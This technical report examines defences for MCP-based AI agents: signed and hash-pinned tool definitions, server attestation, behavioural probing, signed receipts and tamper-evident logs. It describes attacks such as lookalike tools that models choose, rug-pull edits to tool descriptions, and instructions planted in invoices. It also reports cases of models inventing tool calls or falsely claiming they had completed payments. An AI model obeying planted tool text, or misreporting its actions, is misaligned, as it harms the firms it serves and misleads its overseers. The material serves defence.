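Outside researchers or their software identified at least five of the six malware cases. They could do this because the malicious code was public, so anyone could download and test it. By contrast, a fraudulent invoice with planted instructions would be in one firm's mailbox, which no security company is scanning for research.

If such an invoice redirected a payment, the payment server would log a valid call, and the firm might never connect the loss with its assistant. To find the cause, an investigator would need the email and a record of what the model had read before it wrote the call, and the host might not have kept that record. The firm would probably report the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, so nobody would add it to a list of MCP incidents.

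Investigators can fail to find how an attacker got in even after the break-in is discovered. In November 2026 an attacker sent a malicious update for cPGuard, a security product, to about 2,950 web hosting servers (Help Net Security, *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, 2026). The attacker also took the contact details and hashed passwords of about 7,900 customers. OPSShield, which makes cPGuard, still didn't know how the attacker had first gained control of its billing server, because its logs had not recorded the decisive request. MCP played no known part in the attack, but a company with similarly incomplete logs could not have ruled out MCP's involvement.

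Many victims also don't report attacks. In ZDFheute's *Experte*, Johannes Kinder, a professor of software security in Munich, says that German police received reports of around 1,000 cyber incidents a day in 2025 and that many more go unreported. He is talking about cybercrime in general, and ordinary malware goes unreported too, so the unreported cases may not be mostly attacks on models.

Criminals may also prefer malware for now because it is more reliable than planted text. A fake server runs its code every time a host starts it, whichever model the user has chosen. Planted text works only if the model follows it, which happened anywhere from almost never to most of the time in laboratory tests. Attackers have little need for planted text while users install unknown servers with full access to their computers.

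That could change if more users run servers in sandboxes and operators add the missing login checks, because planted text would then become more attractive to attackers. Better models would make it less attractive, because it would fail more often. The victims may change as well. Most of the malware cases depended on somebody installing software from GitHub or a package registry. Accounts clerks rarely do that, but they open invoices from strangers every day. Once an assistant can pay those invoices, an attacker has a reason to write one that targets the model.

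## Signing tool definitions and checking server identity

In several of the known incidents, people installed a fake copy of a genuine server or received an update that made a working server malicious. The protections that MCP borrows from the web do not prevent either attack. TLS confirms that the client has reached the address it asked for, and OAuth lets a user authorize the client to use the server. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that neither protocol establishes whether the host's operator has accepted the server as a source of tools. An attacker who buys a lookalike domain can get a valid certificate for it and run a working OAuth login.

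TLS and OAuth also don't check whether a server's tools are still the ones the employee approved. A server can rewrite a tool definition while keeping the same address, certificate and login. A typical host accepts every tool the server lists, so approving a server also means approving every tool it adds later.

### Two tools that look the same

In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) measured how models choose tools when nothing ties a tool to its provider. They connected five models to a genuine server, which offered a tool for fetching and storing a dataset, and to an attacker's server, which offered one tool. They varied the attacker's tool and made 50 requests to each model in each condition. The table shows the share of requests in which the model chose the attacker's tool.

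| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description and inputs | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description, unrelated inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description, matching inputs | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Different name, description claiming official approval, matching inputs | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |

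Copying the name had almost no effect unless the attacker's tool also accepted the right inputs. Three models chose the attacker's full copy every time, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Random choice between two lookalikes would be wrong about half the time, so the 100% rates probably also reflect some detail of the test, such as the order of the tools. An attacker can't rely on the same advantage with every host.

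Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user to choose in the other 94% of requests involving the full copy. Asking is safer, but the user can answer correctly only if the host shows which server each tool comes from. Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that the host should bind every tool to a verified provider rather than rely on the tool's name, description or inputs.

### Pinning a hash

Binding a tool to its server does not stop that server from changing the tool. Suppose the employee approves the currency converter while its definition is harmless. The host first puts the definition into canonical form, a standard layout like the one used for signed agent cards:

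```json
{"description":"Converts amounts. Call before foreign payments.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"amount":{"type":"number"},"currency":{"type":"string"}},"required":["amount","currency"],"type":"object"},"name":"convert_currency"}
```

The host computes the SHA-256 hash of this line, here labelled A, and stores it with the server's address and the tool's name. A month later, the converter's author changes one word of the description:

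```json
"description":"Converts amounts. Call before all payments."
```

A scanner looking for hidden commands would find nothing wrong, but the model may now send the amount of every payment to the converter's author. When the client next fetches the tool list, the host repeats the calculation and gets a different hash, B. It then responds in four steps:

1. It compares B with A and finds a mismatch.
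2. It keeps the new definition out of the model's context.
3. It shows the employee the old and new wording.
4. It stores B if the employee approves the change, and otherwise blocks the tool.

The host has to withhold the definition from the model, because tool shadowing works even if the model never calls the tool. The hash must also cover every field the model sees, including the descriptions of individual inputs. Even an invisible character changes the hash, so pinning catches edits that a person comparing the two texts would miss.

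Pinning preserves the text the employee approved, including any malicious instructions already in it. It also depends on the employee reading the changes, which becomes less likely if every spelling correction triggers a new approval request. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, lists pinning among the functions of mcp-scan, the scanner that missed most of the malicious servers in the laboratory tests.

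### ETDI: signed and numbered definitions

To tie a definition to its author as well, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed that developers sign each definition together with a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. Any change requires a new version and a new signature. The client's check, which they set out in pseudo-code, works as follows:

1. Verify the signature with the developer's public key, and reject the tool if it fails.
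2. If the tool is new, ask the user to approve it.
3. If the version number is the same but the hash has changed, record possible tampering and ask again.
4. If the version is newer, ask again.
5. If the version is older, allow it, warn the user or block it, depending on the host's policy.
6. Store the version, hash and permissions as the approved ones.

The fifth step is a weak point because an attacker who controls the server could offer an old version that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature. A client with a lax policy would accept that version, and the last step would record it as approved. A client can avoid this by blocking older versions by default.

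Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool. The tool's developer changes the code on the server so that the tool uploads financial documents, but keeps the old version number. ETDI would catch this only if the developer also changed something in the signed definition. The definition can include a hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the replies it gives. Checking that hash would reveal a new input, but not code that steals files while returning the usual wallpaper.

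Bhatt and colleagues published a prototype to show that ETDI is feasible. They report no attack tests or timings, so the evidence for the design is their argument about how it works.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Metere's design checks the server before it considers any tools. It is part of Enclawed, a software product for running agents that Metere's company develops. A server publishes a small signed document at a fixed path on its domain, `/.well-known/enclawed-clearance.json`. For the payment server, it could look like this:

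```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "payments.example",
  "publisher": "example-payments",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["payments.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-payments-2026",
  "signature": "[SIGNATURE]"
}
```

`clearance` is the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. The host keeps a trust root, a list of the public keys its operator has accepted in advance, with the levels that each key may vouch for. It locks this list at startup, so planted text cannot lead the agent to add an attacker's key. Before it uses the server, the host checks the following in order and stops at the first failure:

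1. The document is readable and lists `mcp-server` as a capability.
2. It contains a key ID and a signature.
3. The key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows this key to vouch for the claimed clearance.
6. The signature matches the document's canonical form.
7. The clearance is high enough for the task.
8. The server's address is in `netAllowedHosts`, if the document has such a list.

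A document must pass all eight checks, so their order doesn't affect the final verdict, but it does determine what the host relies on before reaching it. The host finds the key in the trust root before verifying the signature. This avoids using a key that the server supplied, which is the mistake that lets an attacker forge a signed agent card. The host compares the clearance and the address with its own requirements only after verifying the signature, which confirms that nobody altered them. The fifth check reads the claimed clearance earlier, but this is safe because an altered document fails the sixth. Running the simple checks first also saves the host from verifying signatures on obviously invalid documents.

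Even after a server passes these checks, the model can use only the tools that the operator has listed for that server. The host refuses a request for any other tool before it sends anything over the network. The list for Google's Gmail server includes tools for searching mail and creating drafts but not `delete_everything`, so a request for that tool fails even if the server offers it.

In Metere's evaluation, the host rejected all 31 disguised tool names and all 12 invalid documents in the hand-written tests, and accepted both valid documents. A language model then generated 27,025 more tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected them all. These large totals add little evidence, because the host accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. The hand-written tests were more useful because they exposed an earlier flaw that let an attacker reuse a valid document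 at another address. The eighth check now prevents this. Metere does not report how much delay the checks add.

Metere also tested Enclawed on Google's live Gmail server, where it let a permitted tool through and blocked one that wasn't permitted. Google does not publish a clearance document, so Enclawed relies on its own signed connector. The Gmail test is therefore stronger evidence for the closed tool list than for the eight checks.

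The signed document also does not cover the wording of tool definitions. An approved currency converter could pass every check and then rewrite the description of a permitted tool. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitoring program, so a firm using this design would still need to pin hashes.

### SMCP, MCPShield and signed registries

A firm with ten servers could manage its own list of keys, but a market with thousands probably needs a shared list. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry of trusted components that covers users, agents, servers, models and datasets. Each component gets a 32-character identity code and a digital credential. The code has fields for the component type, issuing authority, organization and year, followed by a checksum that catches copying mistakes. Anyone can calculate a checksum, so components prove their identity with the credential.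 Client and server check each other's credentials before a session starts, and later requests carry a record of who delegated the task to whom.

Hou and colleagues support the design with a worked use case and a table that matches 26 risks to SMCP's controls. They describe no attack tests, and some of the matches are doubtful. For example, according to the table, the registry prevents preference manipulation by checking that a tool's description is signed and authentic. But a tool's author can also sign a misleading promotional description, which would sway the model's choice just as much.

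MCPShield, a design in Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, has the server sign a compact record for each tool:

record = Sign(H(definition) ‖ version ‖ time ‖ H(dependencies))

H is a hash function and ‖ joins the parts. Before every call, the host verifies the signature, compares the definition's hash with the approved one, checks that the version has not gone backwards, and compares the dependencies with a list of known good hashes. The version check closes the gap in ETDI's fifth step. The dependency hash could reveal the kind of drift Corelight found if the host calculates it from the installed packages. The host can't do this for a remote server, so it has to accept the hash the server provides.

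Acharya and Gupta estimate that these checks would add less than 2 milliseconds to a call, compared with at least 500 milliseconds for a typical model response. They have not built the system. They claim that MCPShield as a whole covers 91% of 23 attack types, but that figure comes from matching its planned features to a list, not from tests.

MCPShield also writes every record to an attestation log. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Narajala and Habler, 2025) had suggested a similar registry of approved tools and hashes that nobody can edit without detection. One way to build it is with a Merkle tree, which condenses many entries into a single hash that changes if an old entry is changed. Gaire and colleagues describe a registry for ETDI that stores developers' public keys, signed definitions and a history of changes.

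A public log helps most against a server that sends different definitions to different users. Suppose the converter's author shows a poisoned definition only to this firm. If the firm's host refuses definitions that are missing from the log, the author has to publish the poisoned one where researchers can find it. Somebody still has to read the log, and the first victims may lose money before anyone does.

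*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) combines a log with a check on each request. The system turns a tool request into a structured record, checks it against policy and signs it. Before the tool runs, the system verifies the signature and the record's freshness, so an old authorization does not permit a new call.

### When the attacker can sign

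A signature makes changes to a tool's definition or program detectable, but does not make either safe. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the version that copied users' mail. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested such a case with a signed tool that correctly reads text from scanned documents. Hidden code in the tool keeps documents from earlier calls and adds them to the next request it sends to its text-recognition service. If an employee scans a salary sheet and then an invoice, the service receives both, although the firm allowed it to see only the invoice.

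The tool leaked data in all three trials even though it had a valid signature and the publisher's key was pinned. It also leaked data in all three trials under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits where a tool may send data, because it sent the stolen documents to a permitted address. Three trials is a small sample, but the hidden code does the same thing each time and does not depend on manipulating a model's output.

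Signing still limits who can attack. Someone who buys a server's expired domain or takes over its registry page cannot sign as the original developer without the private key. A signature also ties a harmful release to a key that hosts can then reject. Neither benefit protects the first victims of a dishonest developer or a thief who has the key.

Acharya and Gupta accept that signatures cannot show whether a tool still behaves as described. They suggest reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code and confirm that it produces exactly the program being distributed. This check would expose code that a developer added only to the finished program, but it works only for software that the firm downloads, not for a remote server.

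Aun and colleagues limit the data that a tool can access instead of judging its code. Their method, germline execution, starts each call in fresh copies of the tool that have never held user data. Each copy gets only the documents that its destination may receive, and the system deletes it after the call. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The method requires the firm to run the server itself and to label its data correctly. It also protects only against leaks, so a signed payment tool could still send money to the wrong account.

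### ProbeID: testing what a tool does

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a tool's identity by its responses. When the firm approves a tool, ProbeID records its responses to up to 512 test inputs. Later, it secretly picks some of those inputs, resends them and compares the new responses with the old ones, ignoring details such as timestamps. If several tools are presented as the approved one, ProbeID selects the closest match. It selects none if no tool is close enough or if two are too similar.

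The formula for repeated attacks also applies here. If a replacement tool returns different answers on 5% of inputs, 32 random probes have about an 81% chance of exposing it. A currency converter that attacks only on amounts above 50,000 euros would pass every test unless a recorded input was that large.

Chen and colleagues also prove how many random probes (m) are enough to pick the genuine tool out of N candidates, provided that it is among them:

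m > (2/γ²) ln(2N/δ)

Here δ is the accepted chance of choosing the wrong tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, γ is how much further the wrong tools' answers are from the recorded ones, on average, than the genuine tool's answers. With γ = 0.2 and δ = 5%, nine candidates require 295 probes and 18 require 329, so an attacker gains little by flooding a registry with copies.

In Chen and colleagues' own tests, ProbeID picked the right tool from among eight lookalikes 95.6% of the time. Methods that compared only descriptions did little better than chance. A simple check for identical answers matched ProbeID's score, so the benefit comes more from testing behaviour than from ProbeID's way of measuring differences.

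A rug pull differs because the genuine tool is no longer available for comparison. The researchers applied the check for identical answers to ten altered tools. The recorded inputs could reveal the change in eight of them. For those eight, the check wrongly accepted the altered version 15.4% of the time with eight probes, 0.6% with 32 and never with 64 or more. It always accepted the other two because none of the recorded inputs triggered the changed behaviour.

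Those two tools also limited ProbeID's benefit in a test with a working agent. Altered tools gave the agent wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it, even though ProbeID used every recorded input. The agent scored 100% on task completion in both cases, so an ordinary performance test would have missed the errors.

The output of legitimate tools can also change. Over eleven weeks, the researchers repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 real servers and found that seven gave different answers, although the configured server versions had not changed. Three were weather tools whose content had changed, and three formatted error messages differently after a reinstall. The seventh recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The researchers found no sign of malice, but a strict check could have blocked all seven until someone recorded new answers.

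ProbeID also has to run the tools it tests. The firm can safely ask its converter for exchange rates, but it can't test `send_payment` by sending hundreds of payments, so it would need a test account. A full check of a slow remote tool can take minutes. ProbeID also misses data theft that doesn't change a tool's answers, including the hidden copying in Aun and colleagues' signed tool.

### Distributing and cancelling keys

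Bhatt and colleagues list three ways to give a host the right public keys: include them with the host software, fetch them from a trusted registry, or rely on a public-key infrastructure, in which recognised authorities vouch for keys. If the keys come with the host software, its vendor decides which developers are trusted. A registry or an authority can serve many hosts, but a break-in at either one could expose all of those hosts to forged tools.

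Keys also need a way to expire or be cancelled early. Metere's trust root can include an expiry date for each key, but the signed documents have no expiry date. Hosts also have no online service that warns them of a stolen key. If a thief copies the payment company's signing key in January and it expires in December, the thief can sign valid documents until December unless the firm removes the key sooner. To remove it, the firm would have to restart the host with a new list, because the host locks its trust root at startup.

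ETDI's OAuth version allows faster revocation because an identity provider issues a token for each version of a tool and can revoke it. SMCP's registry can likewise lock an account or revoke a credential. The host then depends on a service that may be offline, and its developer must decide whether tools should stop working during an outage. If a signing key is stolen, the times in MCPShield records cannot show which signatures came before the theft, because the thief can write any date. An independent log can show when each record first appeared.

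None of these proposals measures how much time or money signing would take for a small developer. Bhatt and colleagues expect developers to manage credentials, tokens and permissions, and under SMCP, people who register an agent submit documentation and hashes of its code, model and dependencies. The developer of a free currency converter might reasonably decide that this is too much work. Hosts that block unsigned tools would exclude such developers, but if hosts only show a warning, attackers can leave their tools unsigned and hope that users ignore it.

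Hash pinning requires no work from developers, because the host does all of it. A firm can also vouch for a server itself, as Enclawed does for Gmail. That shifts the work to the firm, which has to review the server and keep its approval up to date.

### What MCP requires today

MCP does not require tool definitions to be signed or pinned by hash, nor does it require new approval when a definition changes. In November 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues still found no mandatory way to tie a tool to a verified provider across servers. The charter of MCP's Security Interest Group, which Chen and colleagues cite, lists tool identity and changes to a running tool as open problems.

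The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, required publishers to prove that they controlled the GitHub account or web domain in their server's name. This makes it harder to list a server under someone else's name, but it does not stop a running server from changing its tool definitions.

Metere wants MCP's maintainers to adopt a standard format for signed server documents. A company can add its own format today, but only hosts that have agreed to support it can use the documents, so server operators have little reason to publish any. The standard would be optional and would leave existing MCP messages unchanged. Hash pinning requires no such agreement because each host can compute and store the hashes on its own.

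## Signed records of tool outputs

A receipt is a signed or authenticated record that a particular tool call happened and returned particular data. It can give a host lasting evidence of what the tool returned, which checking the tool's definition and its server's identity does not provide.

### What a receipt contains

When the mail server returns the paper supplier's email, it could attach a receipt like this one:

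```json
{
  "server": "mail.firm.example",
  "tool": "read_message",
  "arguments_hash": "[HASH OF THE ARGUMENTS]",
  "output_hash": "[HASH OF THE EMAIL TEXT]",
  "nonce": "[RANDOM VALUE FROM THE HOST]",
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:31:07Z",
  "key_id": "mail-2026",
  "signature": "[SIGNATURE OVER ALL THE FIELDS ABOVE]"
}
```

The `server` and `tool` fields identify what answered the call. `arguments_hash` ties the answer to the request, so nobody can pass off the text of another message as the reply to a request for `msg-118`. `output_hash` is the fingerprint of the returned text. The firm also has to keep the email, because the hash is useless in a later dispute without the text to compare it with.

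`nonce` is a new random number that the host sends with each call. The host accepts only a receipt that contains that number. MCP's `id` field can't replace the nonce, because it may be a small number such as 7 that recurs in other conversations.

`time` comes from the server's clock and helps an auditor put events in order, but software can check it incorrectly. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) describes a prototype that accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because it calculated a negative age and treated the record as fresh. `key_id` identifies the public key in the host's trust root that the host should use to check `signature`.

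### Who holds the key

A signed receipt protects only against parties that do not have the signing key. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the tool server should hold the key. Most monitoring products record an agent's actions from inside the agent's own software, so an intruder who controls that software can also rewrite the record. The tool server receives the call directly and usually belongs to someone other than the agent's operator.

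| Key holder | What a valid receipt shows | Who could still forge one |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | The server's key signed this output for this call | The server's operator or an intruder there |
| Host | The host's software recorded this call and output | Anyone who controls the host |
| Separate proxy or notary | A program between host and server saw this exchange | Whoever controls that program |

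A host that signs its own receipts can still catch the model's mistakes, because the model only writes text and never sees the key. But those receipts would not help a supplier who suspects the firm of inventing an email. If the server signs the receipts instead, the firm has to trust the server. The developer of postmark-mcp could have issued a correct-looking receipt for every email while the server sent a secret copy.

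### Why shared secrets and TLS recordings do not convince outsiders

Suppose the mail server and the firm's host share a secret, and each receipt carries a message authentication code instead of a signature. If the firm pays a fraudulent invoice and shows the receipt to its insurer, the insurer can't rely on the code, because the firm's host could have generated the code for an email it made up.

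A recording of an ordinary HTTPS session has the same defect. At the start of a TLS connection, the server proves its identity with its certificate. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) explains that the two sides then derive shared session keys, which encrypt and authenticate the data. The server's signature covers the opening handshake but not the email that follows. Since the host also has the session keys, it could encrypt a false email that looks exactly like the server's traffic. TLS lets the host verify during the session that the data came from the server, but the recording can't prove this to anyone else.

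### The invoice in four cases

Suppose the mail server and the payment server both sign receipts, and the host checks the receipts before any output enters the model's context.

An attacker controls a gateway that decrypts traffic between the mail server and the host, and changes the account number in the supplier's email. The host hashes the text it received, and the result doesn't match `output_hash`. If the attacker also replaces the hash in the receipt, the signature no longer verifies. The host discards the email in either case.

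In another case, there is no attacker. The model reports to the employee that it asked the payment server about invoice 2041 and that the invoice is unpaid, but it never made the call. No receipt exists, so there is no invalid signature to detect. The host can detect the false report only by comparing the model's statements with its stored receipts.

Now suppose the firm paid the invoice yesterday, and today the assistant does ask the payment server about it. The attacker's gateway blocks the current answer and returns the server's answer from last week, "not paid", with its original receipt. The server, tool, arguments, output hash and signature are all correct, and only the nonce and the time are wrong. A host that ignored both would accept the old answer and pay the supplier twice.

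Finally, an intruder with access to the supplier's mailbox sends an invoice with their own bank account number. The mail server returns the email exactly as it arrived and signs an accurate receipt.

| Case | Receipt | Signature | Output hash | Nonce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output altered on the way | Present | Valid | Wrong | Correct | Rejected |
| Call invented by the model | Missing | None | None | None | Caught if the host looks for a receipt |
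| Old output replayed | Present | Valid | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
| Genuine email, false bank details | Present | Valid | Correct | Correct | Accepted |

The fraudulent email passes verification because the receipt accurately records what the mail server returned, not who owns the bank account. Authentic data can therefore be false, and it can also be unsafe for a model to read if it contains planted instructions. To catch this fraud, the firm would have to compare the account number with one it already holds or telephone the supplier.

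### Checking the model's story against receipts

Most tests of receipts examine tool calls that the model invents, which can happen without an attacker. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the host's software runs each tool and writes a receipt with a message authentication code. The receipt also stores the number of results and selected facts, such as the senders of emails. The model labels each claim in its answer as a direct tool output, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or something else. The software then compares the claims with the receipts.

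Basu inserted false statements into 1,200 answers in four languages and left 600 others correct. NabaOS caught a reported 91% of the false statements and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers, adding about 12 milliseconds to each answer. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences caught 45% of the false statements. NabaOS detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented web sources. The 91% figure looks too high, because the benchmark contains equal numbers of all six error types and their detection rates average 87%.

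Basu says that changing the result count would invalidate the code, but the paper's formula for the code covers only the receipt's ID, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the count or the selected facts without detection. The inserted errors were also simple, such as "five emails" where the tool had returned three, and real mistakes may be subtler.

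When the system marked a claim "Fully Verified", the claim was correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the exceptions came from tools that returned wrong data. Basu warns that an attacker who controls a tool could get false information displayed with that label. A host could avoid misleading users by writing "returned by the mail server" instead of "verified".

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing key out of the host's agent software and into a separate proxy that starts each local MCP server and relays its messages. The proxy's receipts record whether a call succeeded, failed, was rejected before it ran, or ended when the server crashed. A small language model then looks for claims of completed actions in the assistant's reply, and the software searches for a receipt showing that a matching call succeeded. This check should catch an assistant that writes "I have paid the invoice"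 after a failed transfer.

On 250 test replies, the system judged 93.2% correctly in a median of 17.9 milliseconds. No tools were available in 100 of these replies, so they tested claim detection more than receipt matching. The system did worse on 60 replies from agents whose calls really passed through the proxy. It caught 25 of the 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable replies (38%). Six of these false alarms involved tool names the software did not recognize, and seven involved honest reports that an action had failed.

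The receipts still helped, since without them the same software wrongly flagged 24 of the 34 acceptable replies. Maxwell considers the false alarms acceptable because each requires only one retry, while a missed false claim can corrupt later work. But an accounts clerk who sees an alarm on every third correct reply may stop reading the alarms. The proxy also covers only local servers, and only if the agent can't bypass it, for example through a command shell. A server that falsely reports success still gets a valid receipt.

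### Tying a claim to its source

A genuine receipt for a tool output can be cited for a claim it doesn't support. Suppose the assistant tells the employee that the supplier has a new bank account and cites a signed email. The email is real, but the assistant read it last month and it concerns another supplier. A separate log of tool calls would not reveal the switch if it showed only that the cited email and the relevant one both existed.

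*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) computes one combined hash over a claim's exact wording, the cited passage, the document version and the sequence of events in the run. Moving a claim or citation to another run changes the hash. The check caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts (99.6%) to swap such parts and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid records. With citations and the event log kept as separate records, the check caught only 18% of attempts to attach a claim to the wrong evidence, compared with 99% for the combined hash.

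Checking a record is much faster than rerunning the agent's whole task to compare results. Writing the record took 0.19 milliseconds, checking it took 0.47 milliseconds, and checking the stored version again later took 1.31 milliseconds. Rerunning the task took 16.88 seconds.

Hu and colleagues wrote 16 misleading claims that shared many words with their cited passages, and a word-matching test accepted all 16. For example, "The supplier's account has not changed" shares most of its words with a sentence saying that the account has changed. A stricter test of meaning still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separate set of 384 pairs. The hashes establish which passage the assistant cited, but somebody still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The design also relies on the software that records the run, so an intruder who compromised that software could write a false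 history and hash it correctly.

### Gateways that change an output

Some gateways alter outputs for good reasons. The firm might run a filter that removes personal details from emails before the model reads them. The filtered text would no longer match the mail server's hash, so a strict host would reject every email the filter changed.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) addresses the same problem for language models accessed through web APIs. The provider signs a record linking the hash of a request to the hash of the response. Each trusted gateway that rewrites something adds its own signed record, linking the hash of what it received to the hash of what it passed on. The client checks that the records form an unbroken chain. AEX covers model responses, but a mail server and a filter could use the same arrangement. The signatures would show which gateway changed the email, but the firm would still have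 to trust the change.

In 100 runs on one computer, the checks took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. The tests used a simulated provider rather than a commercial one, so the figures leave out real network delays. Guan also notes that the signature does not prove that a response is true, that a particular version of a model produced it, or that the provider added no hidden instructions.

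### Signing only one channel

Leong's prototype attaches a message authentication code to every record in an agent's long-term memory and drops any record that fails the check before the model can read it. Because the prototype signs only memory, an attacker who cannot forge a record can still place the same instructions in a fake tool output. This weakness follows from the design. Leong no longer relies on earlier figures for how often models obeyed such outputs, because the records of those trials are missing.

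In a simulation with 37 models, Leong replaced unsigned memory records and tool outputs with a notice that verification had failed. None of the 10,245 responses carried out the attack. Because the models never received the harmful text, the test supports removing unsigned content from every channel but provides little evidence of how well the codes resist forgery.

Leong also tested the check with 750 bad records. Some had the wrong key, altered content or no code, and others were out of date or reused an old nonce. The software rejected all 750, as a correct program must. This result shows that the software works, but it does not measure resistance to new attacks.

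The more informative test used records with valid codes. A legitimate source had authenticated text containing an instruction to delete files, and the agent already had permission to delete files in one folder. When the instruction named files in that folder, the agent deleted them in 31 of 42 trials. As in the fraudulent email example, the instruction had a valid code, but nobody at the firm wanted it carried out.

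### Logs that expose missing entries

Individual receipts do not reveal a deletion. An intruder who removes the receipt for one payment leaves all the others valid. A hash-chained log makes the gap visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

H is the hash function, rᵢ is the new receipt and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the log so far. Suppose the log contains receipts for reading the invoice, checking its status and paying it. If the intruder deletes the status check, the hash stored with the payment no longer matches the one computed from the remaining receipts. AEX chains the pieces of a streamed response in the same way, so the client detects any that are missing or out of order.

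An intruder who controls the whole log can get around this by changing an entry and recalculating every later hash, or by deleting the most recent entries. To detect this, the firm needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. For example, it could send the hash to its accountants every evening. Any change to the entries up to that evening would then produce a hash that doesn't match the accountants' copy.

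Figuera's protocol, Sello, replaces the accountants with a public log whose state independent witnesses sign. It works as follows:

1. The assistant calls the payment server with a token that contains the firm's public encryption key.
2. The server acts on the call, writes a receipt, encrypts it so that only the firm can read it, and signs the result.
3. The server publishes the encrypted receipt in the log.
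4. The firm later searches the log for its token's reference, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

Sello also uses the log's clock to limit the damage from a stolen signing key. Once the payment company revokes the key, the firm rejects any receipt logged after then, whatever date the receipt gives. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking one took 0.28. These times exclude sending the receipt to a real log, which the server could do after answering the call. Each signed receipt is 467 bytes.

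A public log can still return an incomplete list of receipts. If it holds twenty receipts for the firm's token and returns ten, all ten pass every check. To guard against this, the firm can download the whole log, use several logs, or demand a signed statement that the list is complete. Sello does not yet support such statements. No log can record an action that bypasses the servers that issue receipts, and Figuera notes that an empty log may mean the agent was idle or hidden.

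### What receipts give away

A hash hides a long email well, but someone can recover a short answer by hashing every possible value until one matches. If a tool returns only an amount below 100,000 euros, there are ten million possible values in cents, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds. If the answer is either "paid" or "not paid", there are only two values to try.

Adding a random value to the data before hashing prevents this if the value stays secret. AEX mixes a client's nonce into the hash of the request, but its sample records also include the nonce, so anyone who obtains a whole record can still test guesses. The nonce still makes it harder to tell that two requests were the same. AEX does not add it to the hash of an ordinary, unstreamed response.

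Sello's encryption protects the contents better, but anyone who reads the log can still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token. A competitor who learned the firm's token reference could count the firm's calls to the bank. A firm that keeps its log private avoids this exposure but has to persuade outsiders that it hasn't edited the log.

### Proof from a server that signs nothing

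A mail provider may not want to issue receipts, but TLS notarization gets a transferable record from an ordinary HTTPS server without its cooperation. According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), the host and a second party, the notary, jointly run the client's side of the TLS connection. Each holds only part of the session keys, so the host can't forge the server's traffic alone. Only the host can read the email. When the session ends, the notary signs a short commitment to the encrypted session, and the host can later show selected parts of the session to an auditor.

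The auditor has to trust that the host and the notary did not combine their keys to invent an email. A proof the host built from its own recording would not be enough, because the host would know the complete keys.

A session with this protection takes 14.9 seconds on a cable connection and 4.0 seconds on fibre, according to TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026). That may be acceptable for one disputed invoice but not for every email an assistant reads. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) announced a faster method that skips the joint calculation but gives weaker guarantees against a dishonest host. PSE, the research group behind the software, planned a production-ready release for the second half of 2026 and listed support for TLS 1.3, the current version, as paused.

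### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a report containing the program's hash. If the payment server runs there and keeps its signing key inside, an auditor can check which program produced a receipt as well as which key signed it. The server's operator can't easily take the key or alter the program. The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted keys from such hardware.

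*VET Your Agent* estimates that a program takes 1 to 1.3 times as long on this hardware as it does without protection. Producing the signed reports can slow a server more. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), a server that made a separate report for each session handled about 271 small requests a second. Making one report for a batch of sessions raised this to 2,894, or 94.1% of the rate without reports, but clients got their confirmation later. This delay is harmless for an audit record, but a payment might go through before the check is complete.

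The host can also route its traffic to an ordinary server through a proxy that runs in protected hardware and signs a record of that traffic. Because the proxy can read everything in plain text, it is better suited to fetching public exchange rates than to accessing the firm's mailbox.

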